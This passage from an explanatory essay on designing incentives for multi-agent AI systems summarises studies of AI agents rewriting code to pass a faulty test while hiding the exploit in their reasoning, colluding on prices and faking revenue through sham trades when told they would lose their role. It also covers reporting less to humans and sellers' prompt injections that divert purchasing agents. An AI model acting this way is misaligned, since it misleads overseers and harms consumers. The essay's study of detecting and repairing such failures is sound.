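where $B_1$ is the worth of a little more of the measured task, $B_2$ is the worth of a little more of the unmeasured task, and the fraction is how much of the unmeasured task the agent drops for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose another answer is worth 3 cents, another minute of checking is worth 4, and each extra answer displaces half a minute of checking. The best rate is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 cent per answer. If each answer displaced a full minute, the rate would be −1, and the service should charge the agent for volume. But if checking also made later answers quicker to write, the fraction would be negative and the rate should exceed 3 cents.

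The employer can also give the two tasks to different agents, with strong incentive pay for the measured task and a flat wage for the other. If one agent writes and another checks, the writer's piece rate can't draw the checker away from checking. It can still encourage the writer to send the checker many careless drafts, so the service should pay only for drafts that pass the check.

Patterns in ordinary firms fit the theory. Holmström and Milgrom report that owners of franchised fast-food restaurants kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. Franchise owners also benefit if the restaurant gains value over time, so strong rewards for current sales are less likely to make them neglect its future. But the theory was meant to explain why bonuses are so rare, so this fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

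A flat wage is harder to use with agents in training, because a constant reward gives a reinforcement-learning agent nothing to learn from. It suits an agent that already has some reason to do the work, such as a language model trained to follow instructions. Otherwise, the designer has to measure more of what matters. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of scores must put too little effort into the qualities those scores omit.

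### Harm to someone outside the deal

Even a perfect measure of what consumers want omits the effects on everyone else. Suppose a consumer pays a producer 10 for a job that is worth 10 to the consumer. The job costs the producer 6 and harms an outsider by 7. The producer takes the job because it gains 4, but total welfare changes by 10 − 6 − 7 = −3.

With a charge of 7, the producer would lose 3 by taking the job, so it declines. A more efficient producer with a cost of 2 would still gain 10 − 2 − 7 = 1 and take the job. That is the right outcome because welfare also rises by 1, but a ban would have prevented it by stopping both producers.

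Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It requires an authority that can estimate the harm and collect the money. The alternative, which draws on Ronald Coase's work on bargaining, is to cap the total harm, issue permits up to the cap and let producers trade them. The producers that can do the most with each permit will pay the most for it.

### Charges in the agents' environment

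*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* places a VCG mechanism between learning agents and their environment. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. The mechanism carries out the joint action $a^*$ with the highest total value and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = \max_a \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*),$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for joint action $a$. The charge is what the others lose because agent $i$'s wishes count. The mechanism subtracts it from the agent's reward, so an agent that learns to maximise its net reward takes the harm into account. Agents that plan ahead report the future reward they expect, minus the future charges they expect. If the others report truthfully, each agent does best to do the same. The proof assumes that the agents know how their environment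 works, which in practice they would have to learn.

Applied to the job above, with the outsider reporting a harm of 7, the rule gives these results:

| Producer's gain before any charge | Decision | Producer pays | Outsider pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | job doesn't go ahead | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | job goes ahead | 7 | 0 |

Both decisions are right, and the producer pays for any harm it causes. But when the job doesn't go ahead, the outsider pays 4 to avoid a harm of 7, because its objection costs the producer 4. In a similar example in the paper, a seller has to pay to keep something it already owns, and a subsidy fixes the problem. A designer who thinks outsiders have a right to be left alone should charge the producer directly.

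The paper applies its mechanism to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system that pursues its goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything else. The paper argues that, under the mechanism, each further batch becomes less valuable to the maker while the other agents become more eager to stop production. If the next batch is worth 5 to the maker but would leave three other agents worse off by 2 each, the mechanism stops production because their total loss of 6 exceeds the maker's gain of 5.

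The argument doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which every batch stays worth 100 to the maker. The mechanism then lets production continue and charges 6 each time. The paper acknowledges that the agents must have roughly equal power, that one dominant agent could override the rest, and that the maker must not be able to tamper with its own reward. There is also no fundamental way to impose such charges outside platforms built for the purpose.

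### Permits for two refineries

In the paper's cap-and-trade example, two refineries earn 20 cents on each litre of fuel, and one emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other for the same output. If pollution is free, both run at their full capacity of 100 million litres a day and together emit 302,664 tons. A charge of $190 per ton, the assumed cost of the harm, cuts the cleaner refinery's output to 62.7 million litres a day and the dirtier one's to 50.7 million. According to the paper's formula, emissions then fall by about 90%.

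In the capped version, the refineries bid for 15,000 permits a day, each allowing one ton of emissions. Learners rewarded for their own profit settled at an average price of $100 per permit. Learners rewarded for joint profit learned to collude, drove the price to zero, and earned a combined $19.49 million a day. Emissions stay within the cap in either case, so the collusion costs the permit seller money but adds no pollution.

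Whether a charge or a cap is better depends on the true harm. The table shows how welfare (profit before charges, minus harm) changes if a ton does $400 of harm instead of $190. The row for the cap uses the refineries' profit when they collude.

| Rule | Tons per day | Profit before charges | Welfare at $190 per ton | Welfare at $400 per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 302,664 | $40.0m | −$17.5m | −$81.1m |
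| Charge of $190 per ton | about 28,000 | $22.7m | $17.4m | $11.5m |
| Cap of 15,000 tons | 15,000 | $19.5m | $16.6m | $13.5m |

Both the cap and the charge are far better than no rule. The cap is slightly too strict if the estimate of $190 is right, but it does better than the charge if the true figure is $400, because the charge is then too low.

### Who estimates the harm

One objection is that charges only replace one specification problem with another. A designer who couldn't write a complete objective now has to list every harm and set a charge for each.

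Under a cap, somebody still has to know enough about the harm from pollution to choose 15,000 tons instead of 30,000. The paper presents permit trading as a way to find the price of that harm without an informed authority, but the permit price reflects what polluting is worth to the refineries, which may be very different from the harm it does to others.

Asking the injured parties uses knowledge that a regulator may lack, and VCG gives them a reason to report it truthfully. But a person who doesn't know that an answer has spread a rumour about them can't report the harm. Future generations and wildlife can't report anything, so the designer has to choose someone to speak for them. The objective leaves out anyone who can't report and has no representative, just as a market leaves out anyone without a budget.

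The objection is correct, but moving the problem can make it easier. A charge doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In the earlier example, any charge between 4 and 8 stops the producer with a cost of 6 and lets the producer with a cost of 2 go ahead. Different people can also estimate different harms and revise one estimate without rewriting the whole objective. Neither advantage helps with a harm that nobody has noticed.

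### Experiments with a shared proxy

Training can make agents less likely to perform a duty that the reward leaves out. Zarov and colleagues trained organisations of up to nine agents on a collective reward and, as the agents' benchmark scores rose, tested how they responded to misconduct in three scenarios. The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves. None seized control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at every stage of training at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But the agents became less likely to report problems to humans in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell midway through training and then recovered.

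Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. This is plausible, but they didn't isolate the cause. They could test this explanation by training a second organisation with a reward for reporting, and they plan to experiment with such rewards.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) has the best measurements of honesty falling while a proxy rises. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. Training reinforced the message that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Each task had 1,024 items for training and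 another 1,024 for testing, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the audience chose the trained model over its untrained version, so 50% would mean no gain.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Share of choices | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
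| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The trained models won more votes from the simulated audience in all six cases, but harmful messages became more common in five of them, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The gain in persuasion also appeared in a test with real people, where the trained Llama model's sales pitches won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

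The harm is less striking than the percentages in the paper's abstract suggest. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but that amounts to about 3 more posts in every 100. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less misleading, so a shared proxy doesn't always make things worse.

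Both competing messages also came from the same model, so the experiment can't show how separate agents would respond to one another's tactics. Rivals might push each other to take their tactics further, or expose each other's false claims.

Agents can exploit a faulty measure without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rules by writing code to pass the faulty test. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% of agents did so in the first round.

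The team instructions said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so teamwork itself was not responsible for the difference. A designer who describes the proxy as the standard for success may therefore encourage agents to game it.

Agents may also put effort into learning how a measure works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the test's scorer.

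An agent's written reasoning may not reveal that it is gaming a measure. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, agents submitted code that exploited the scoring, but their reasoning omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate. The model could recognise the same tricks as reward hacks, but excused them when it judged its own work.

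## When producers profit without serving consumers

Producers respond to profit even when G is the right objective. If G is welfare, a job raises G by its worth minus its cost, while the producer earns the price minus the cost. Profit is therefore a good guide to G only if the price reflects what the job is worth. The price may not reflect this if buyers can't judge quality, a seller misleads them or their purchasing agents, buyers choose for irrelevant reasons, or sellers keep prices high without improving anything.

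### Work that buyers can't judge

Suppose good work costs a producer 6 cents and is worth 10 to the buyer, while poor work costs 1 cent and is worth 2. Good work adds 4 cents to welfare and poor work adds 1. If buyers can't tell them apart, both sell at the same price. At a price of 6, poor work earns the producer 5 cents and good work earns nothing. Raising the price doesn't help, because poor work stays 5 cents more profitable.

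Producers of poor work also drive out the others. If a share $g$ of the work is good, a buyer should pay at most

$$10g + 2(1-g) = 2 + 8g.$$

The price covers the cost of good work only if at least half of the work is good. Below that share, careful producers lose money and leave, which lowers the price further, until only poor work is for sale, at 2 cents or less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars.

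Prices can fall because buyers can't see quality, but also because good producers are competing. A designer can learn more by having an expert grade a random sample of the work sold. If the grades are unrelated to the prices, and the producers with good grades are the ones leaving, buyers probably can't see quality.

### Making poor work unprofitable

One remedy is the forfeitable bond that Miller and Drexler suggested. If the bond is $D$ and checks catch poor work with probability $q$, then at a price $p$ good work earns $p - 6$ and poor work earns $p - 1 - qD$ on average. Good work pays better when

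$$qD > 5.$$

If the chance of detection is one in four, the bond must be more than 20 cents, twice what good work is worth. If the checks also fail 5% of good work, the bond must rise above 25 cents, and a careful producer loses about 1.25 cents per job to unfair penalties.

A refund needs no deposit, but the producer can lose only the price, so good work pays better than poor work only when $qp > 5$. Since buyers won't pay more than 10 cents, they must catch more than half of all poor work for this to work. Refunds therefore suit results whose faults show up in use. An optional refund can also help buyers choose. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a used-car seller who reassures buyers by offering a warranty, which costs the seller far less if the car is sound than if it isn't.

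When a producer has a reputation to protect, careless work puts its future profits at risk. At a price of 7 cents, good work earns 1 cent per job. If careless work is caught one time in four and being caught ends the producer's business, honest work is more profitable only if the producer expects more than 20 further jobs. At a price of 6 cents, good work earns nothing and a good reputation is worthless, so fierce price competition can undermine quality.

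All three remedies need someone to detect poor work. If a reliable inspection costs 4 cents, inspecting one job in four costs 1 cent per job. That is less than the 3 cents of welfare gained by replacing poor work with good.

| Remedy | Needed when checks catch one poor job in four | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | a deposit above 20 cents | whoever receives forfeited bonds reports good work as poor |
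| Refund | a price above 20 cents, which nobody would pay | buyers claim refunds on good work, or producers close before paying |
| Reputation | more than 20 cents of expected future profit | producers buy reviews or start again under a new name |
| Inspection | a bond, refund or reputation to lose | producers bribe inspectors, or recognise them and take care only with their orders |

### A seller with many names

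In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested reputation in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all run by language models. One dishonest operator controlled up to nine of the seller accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each account. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, along with each seller's reputation, the share of favourable votes among its last ten. When an account's reputation fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. This made it easy to keep cheating, because each new account had a better reputation than the one it replaced.

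Three dishonest accounts received less than 5% of revenue. Nine made up three quarters of the sellers but received only 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. But trade also shrank, from about ten bids per round to six. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers skipping suspicious listings, though the number of honest sellers had also fallen from nine to three.

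The reputations of dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while those of honest sellers stayed near the maximum. Buyers didn't use this difference consistently, so Karten and colleagues told them to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and to check the seller's reputation against the description. With six dishonest accounts, these instructions cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

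The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to buy cars, and added dishonest accounts as it improved. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, so it had most of this ability before training. The sellers' model stayed fixed, and a seller that learned from its failures might evade detection more often. It may be simpler to change the market's rules by starting new accounts with a low reputation, requiring a bond for each account, or requiring the proof of personhood described earlier. But low starting reputations would also make entry harder for honest newcomers.

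### Misleading the purchasing agent

A language model that buys for a consumer has to read what sellers write, so a seller can profit by improving the text instead of the product. Besides ordinary false advertising, a seller can try *prompt injection*, text that imitates an instruction from the model's operator.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated markets for restaurant meals and contractors' services. In the larger version, 100 purchasing agents chose among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. An order that included every item and feature the customer requested was worth twice the average price of those items. Any other order was worth nothing, and the customer lost the money it had paid.

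The agents did fairly well when sellers were honest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total for consumers when the market showed them the three best matches. The agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries, but the commercial models still beat a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored other requirements.

Bansal and colleagues then let a business add fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about its competitors, or prompt injections to its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted ordinary persuasion, but an injected "emergency" message about rival restaurants raised the manipulative restaurant's average to 1.6 payments out of a possible 3. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted every payment. Fake awards and reviews also swayed the small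 models. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

If a seller's share of purchases rises suddenly after it changes only its description, the description may be manipulating the agent. The designer can test this by rewriting the description in neutral words and checking whether the agent still chooses that seller. To prevent manipulation, a marketplace can verify awards itself and send agents prices and features as separate data, without the seller's prose. But this would also remove some of the benefit of using agents, which can ask about details that no listing includes. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping a person in charge of high-stakes purchases.

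### Buyers that take the first offer

Buyers can reward the wrong thing even when nobody deceives them. In the same marketplace, purchasing agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market.

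Accepting the first offer hurts the consumer only if a better one would have arrived later. Suppose a result is worth 10 cents to the consumer, a fast seller offers it for 9, and a slower one would offer it for 6. An agent that accepts the first offer leaves the consumer with 1 cent of surplus instead of 4. Sellers then have a reason to spend money on speed, even if no consumer is in a hurry.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

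A designer can detect such biases by shuffling the order of identical options. Qwen3-4B, for example, picked the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time. The marketplace can then hold all offers until a deadline and show them together in random order, or leave the price comparison to an ordinary program. Waiting delays urgent orders, so the consumer should be able to set the deadline.

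Sellers in the marketplace experiments couldn't learn from earlier sales. If they could, they might discover these biases and exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents. This harms consumers even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement.

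### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. Suppose that in each round a buyer values a job at 10 cents and two producers can each do it for 6. Competition would push the price down to about 6. If both charge 10 and share the work equally, each earns 2 cents per round on average. One of them could charge slightly less and earn almost 4 cents in this round, but if the other responds by charging 6 from then on, neither will earn anything later. Let $\delta$ be the weight a producer gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping the price high is better when

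$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 4,$$

or $\delta \ge 1/2$. With $n$ producers the condition becomes $\delta \ge 1 - 1/n$, which is 0.8 for five. High prices are therefore harder to sustain with more sellers.

As long as the buyer still pays, the high price only moves 4 cents from buyer to sellers. Welfare doesn't change, so the designer has to measure consumer surplus to see the transfer. Welfare falls when some buyers drop out. A buyer who values the job at 8 cents won't pay 10, and each such lost sale reduces welfare by 2 cents.

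*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence of this kind of collusion in real markets. In a study of German petrol stations, margins rose after both firms in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The paper also cites repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with collusion.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, could learn to keep prices high. Critics replied that firms might never use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, answered this objection by testing language models, which need no extra training to set prices.

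The agents' instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices and had no indication that their competitor was a program. Pairs of agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit, profits were close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned selling more by cutting prices, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. An operator could therefore raise prices unintentionally by including a harmless-looking sentence in the instructions.

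Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents did this. They returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars was part of the cause. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

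### How easily high prices break down

The main objection is that these experiments pair nearly identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit, while "short-sighted" agents pursued only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
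|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The objection is serious because real sellers differ in several of these ways at once. It also fits the petrol stations, where margins rose only when both firms used the software. But adding a third seller didn't help, and using models of different sizes hardly changed the final price, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. If most sellers buy similar agents from the same few companies, they may resemble the first row of the table more than the others.

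Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market where goods are identical and the cheapest seller makes every sale, so collusion should be hard to sustain. Most ordinary learning programs ended up pricing near cost. One exception was UCB, which takes each price's average profit so far, adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has tried less often, and picks the price with the highest total. Two UCB sellers stayed near the highest allowed price even after 10 million rounds.

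Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price. In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, while changing only the form of the agent's answer left them high. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each variant was run only five times and the runs varied widely. Keppo and colleagues also found that restricting one seller's access to past prices weakened collusion.

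A marketplace can therefore ask sellers for sealed quotes and show each quote only to the buyer who requested it. Where prices are public, as in most shops, sellers can see them too. Another remedy is to bring in a competitor that undercuts. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a program that learned from its rival's prices and stayed just below them. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds, and the program earned 71% of the profits over the full 300.

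An auditor can test an agent for collusion by running it in a simulation, cutting a rival's price and watching the response. Reading the agent's instructions is not enough, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on what it sees, and its written reasoning may not mention an aim to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues found that their agents answered a low price with several rounds of low prices, then gradually raised them again, which is how a seller would punish undercutting.

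### When competition bankrupts the sellers

Karten and colleagues found the opposite problem in another of their simulated markets. Five firms sold the same product for a year, with a cost of $1 per unit and overheads of $2 a day. When consumers compared three firms at a time, firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another until 87% went bankrupt, and the survivors charged 3.42 times the unit cost. Firms run by GPT-5.4 did much the same, while all the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived and charged 1.94 times the unit cost. Undercutting got worse when consumers could compare all five firms, and at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had instructions to keep prices above cost.

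Training worked better than instructions. When the trained version of Qwen 3.5 9B ran some of the firms as stabilisers, 68% of the other firms survived, compared with none before training. But the stabilisers' instructions not to follow competitors' price cuts could also keep collusive prices high. Prices settled near $2, which is more than the firms needed to cover their costs. If the five firms share 30 sales a day, overheads add about 33 cents to the $1 cost of each unit, so a price of $1.33 would have been enough.

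The overall measure, the Economic Alignment Score, doesn't penalise producers for profiting without serving consumers. It averages stability, resistance to fraud, market survival, and profit, with no term for what consumers pay. The trained model scored 0.79, the highest of 20 models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. Training can therefore improve the chosen measures, but a steady cartel could also score well on three of the four.

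### Sales that reach no consumer

High profits can also come at other producers' expense. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which language models ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as a roaster, about $15,900 in 90 days, partly because it paid about $4 per kilogram for beans when other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this price advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. The farms had only two roasters to sell to, which is a milder form of the single-buyer problem in a supply chain.

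No roaster under evaluation traded with its rival when its only instruction was to maximise profit. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that they would lose their role unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram. Each would record $30,000 of revenue, but consumers would get no more coffee. In a second test, the target was $8,000 of profit. Similar trades could inflate profit too, because each roaster recorded the coffee it bought as an asset at the inflated price. The table shows how many of three runs included such a trade.

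| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trades could also harm real customers. In one run, a roaster refused retailers' orders because roasting would have used up the beans it had recorded at $12,000 per kilogram.

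An auditor can look for pairs of firms that sell similar goods to each other at unusual prices. Revaluing stock at market prices made these trades rare, but two GPT-6 Astra roasters then withheld speciality coffee from retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. One sentence in the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices, but the roasters then pursued their targets in other ways, including selling coffee below cost.

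## Testing a payment rule and repairing it

Each time the instructions or accounting rules blocked one way of faking results, the roasters found another. A designer should expect similar workarounds under any payment rule, and should test the rule before agents earn money under it and keep checking it afterwards.

### Whether pay and G move together

A designer who can compute G can test a reward without training any agents. The designer picks a joint action, changes what one agent does, and works out how that agent's reward and G change. If one rises while the other falls, the reward isn't factored. In the server example, when the users of A split its output equally, an agent that moves from B to A has these effects:

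| Other agents on A | The agent's reward | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rises from 1 to 6 | rises from 3 to 8 |
| 1 | rises from 1 to 4 | rises from 8 to 9 |
| 2 | rises from 1 to 2 | falls from 9 to 6 |

Each agent can face four combinations of the others' choices, since there are two ways for exactly one of them to be on A. The three agents have 12 possible moves of this kind, and reward and G disagree in 3 of them. This 25% rate understates the problem because these agents all learn to choose A, and once they are there, reward and G disagree on every move that one agent can make. The designer should sample changes both at random and around the behaviour the agents learn, and note how much G falls each time.

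When a system has too many possible changes to list, testing 300 at random without finding a disagreement would show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 1%. This calculation takes much less computation than training. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, compared rewards for simulated rovers by visualising how efficient each reward was. In their harder test, this method identified good rewards about 100 times faster than running a full simulation.

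The same kind of count can test G itself. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes, compares a reward's ranking of possible courses of events with a person's ranking. If $P$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings, $Q$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

Suppose an expert ranks five answers by accuracy, which gives ten pairs, and consumers' ratings put seven of those pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order. The coefficient is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, so a G based on ratings is a poor guide to accuracy. The expert doesn't have to rank every answer, because the coefficient can be computed from an incomplete ranking.

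Measuring the gap between rewards can fail to show that a payment rule leads agents to the wrong choices. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) measures the largest gap between a shared reward and the average of the agents' separate rewards. It estimates the gap by random sampling and by searching for the worst cases, but neither method is sure to find the true maximum. The measure is meant for rewards that depend only on each agent's own output. If applied to the equal split of server output, it would find no gap between the average reward and G/3, even though the agents still settle on the wrong servers.

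Changing one agent at a time misses improvements that need two agents to change together. It also covers only the actions the designer thought to include.

### Regret and trained exploiters

The next test measures how much an agent could gain by abandoning the behaviour that the designer wants. Game theorists call this gain *regret*. In the notation used earlier, agent $i$'s regret is

$$\epsilon_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi).$$

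At an equilibrium, every agent's regret is zero. The agents' total regret is one common measure of *exploitability*. When the question-answering service pays a flat fee and both agents do good work, their total regret is 3 cents per job, which is the amount an outsider would have to pay to keep them doing good work.

When there are too many policies to compare, the designer can keep all the agents but one fixed and train that one to earn as much as possible under the rule. The designer should record how both pay and G change. A search agent trained under the flat fee would learn to search quickly, which would raise its profit by 2 cents and lower G from 5 to −1. If training doesn't find a more profitable policy, the rule may be sound, or the trained agent may have been too weak or had too few actions to choose from.

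Tests should also put exploiters under realistic pressure. The roasters, for example, made inflated trades only when they risked losing their role. Some tests should train two exploiters to maximize their combined earnings, because looking for ways a single agent can gain won't reveal collusion, such as a losing producer agreeing to raise its bid in a second-price auction.

Low regret doesn't mean that the result is good. Under the half-share rule, both agents have zero regret when they cut corners, and G is also zero. To find such equilibria, the designer has to train the agents from many starting points. The search agent gains from being thorough only if the writing agent is careful more than half the time, and the writing agent gains from being careful only if the search agent is thorough more than a quarter of the time. If both start below these levels, they learn to cut corners. With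 random starting probabilities, this happens in at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

of runs. A designer who tries only five starting points could easily miss the bad equilibrium, whereas 23 give at least a 95% chance of finding it. It is quicker to start a few runs with the agents already behaving badly and see whether they recover.

### Building a game from simulations

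*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* combines these tests into one procedure. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of this work. The analyst chooses a few strategies for each agent, simulates every combination many times, and records the average payoffs in a table. The table defines a small game, and the analyst finds its equilibria. The analyst then trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against an equilibrium. If that strategy earns more than the equilibrium strategy, the analyst adds it to the table and repeats the process. A widely used version, *policy-space response oracles*, trains the new strategies by deep reinforcement learning.

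The table grows quickly. Five agents with four strategies each have 1,024 combinations, though only 56 need simulating if the agents are interchangeable. Regret can also rise as the analyst adds strategies. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies in which the equilibrium's regret is 3 after the analyst adds the first, 4 after the second, 5 after the third and zero after the fourth. So even if the last few exploits were small, the analyst can't be sure that the rule is safe.

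Running too few simulations can make a combination of strategies look like an equilibrium when it isn't one. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games, each with 27 combinations of bidding strategies. With 100 simulations per combination, many combinations falsely looked like equilibria, but these steadily disappeared as the number of simulations rose to 1,000.

An analyst can estimate this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the regret each time. In a simple auction with 20 simulations per combination, 50 such samples gave an average regret of 0.24 and a 95% level of 0.72. The true regret, which can be calculated exactly in such a simple game, was 0.01. The bootstrap estimate was too high, but it was far more useful than a general statistical bound, which guaranteed only that the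 payoffs were accurate to within 5.63.

The method can show that a proposed repair won't work. In the first tournament of a simulated supply chain, programs acting as computer manufacturers bought far too many parts. In a 2006 study that the survey describes, Vorobeychik and colleagues tested whether a higher storage cost would stop them. They built a separate game for each of several storage costs, so that the manufacturers could adapt to each one. Purchases fell as the cost rose, but no cost within a reasonable range solved the problem. One simulation of this tournament took seven hours of processor time. In a related study, correcting for random variation in consumer demand cut the number of simulations needed by up to half.

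These results hold only for the strategies in the table. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects equilibria among the tested strategies to equilibria among all possible ones, and that the simulator may be inaccurate.

### Inferring the objective from behaviour

If a system keeps settling into unexpected behaviour, the designer can ask which objective that behaviour would maximise. Under the equal split, for example, the three agents on the servers are in effect pursuing the potential of their game instead of G, and the potential is highest when all three are on A.

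*Inverse reinforcement learning* automates this reasoning by searching for rewards that would explain the observed behaviour. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Three agents on A might be maximising their own output, or might have learned to always pick A. The designer can find out which by changing the conditions. If server B starts to produce 3 units per user, an agent maximising its output will leave A, where it gets only 2, while an agent that always picks A will stay.

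For groups of language-model agents, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, describe a hidden aim by a weight $\lambda$. An agent behaves as if it were maximising

$$(1-\lambda)\,G + \lambda\,C,$$

where $C$ is an objective that some of the agents share and the designer doesn't know about. With $\lambda = 0$ an agent serves only G, and with $\lambda = 1$ it serves only $C$. The agents don't calculate this weight, which is a way for an auditor to describe their behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose a plan with G at 9 and C at 1, or a plan with G at 6 and C at 5. It chooses the second, which makes sense only if

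$$6(1-\lambda) + 5\lambda \;\ge\; 9(1-\lambda) + \lambda,$$

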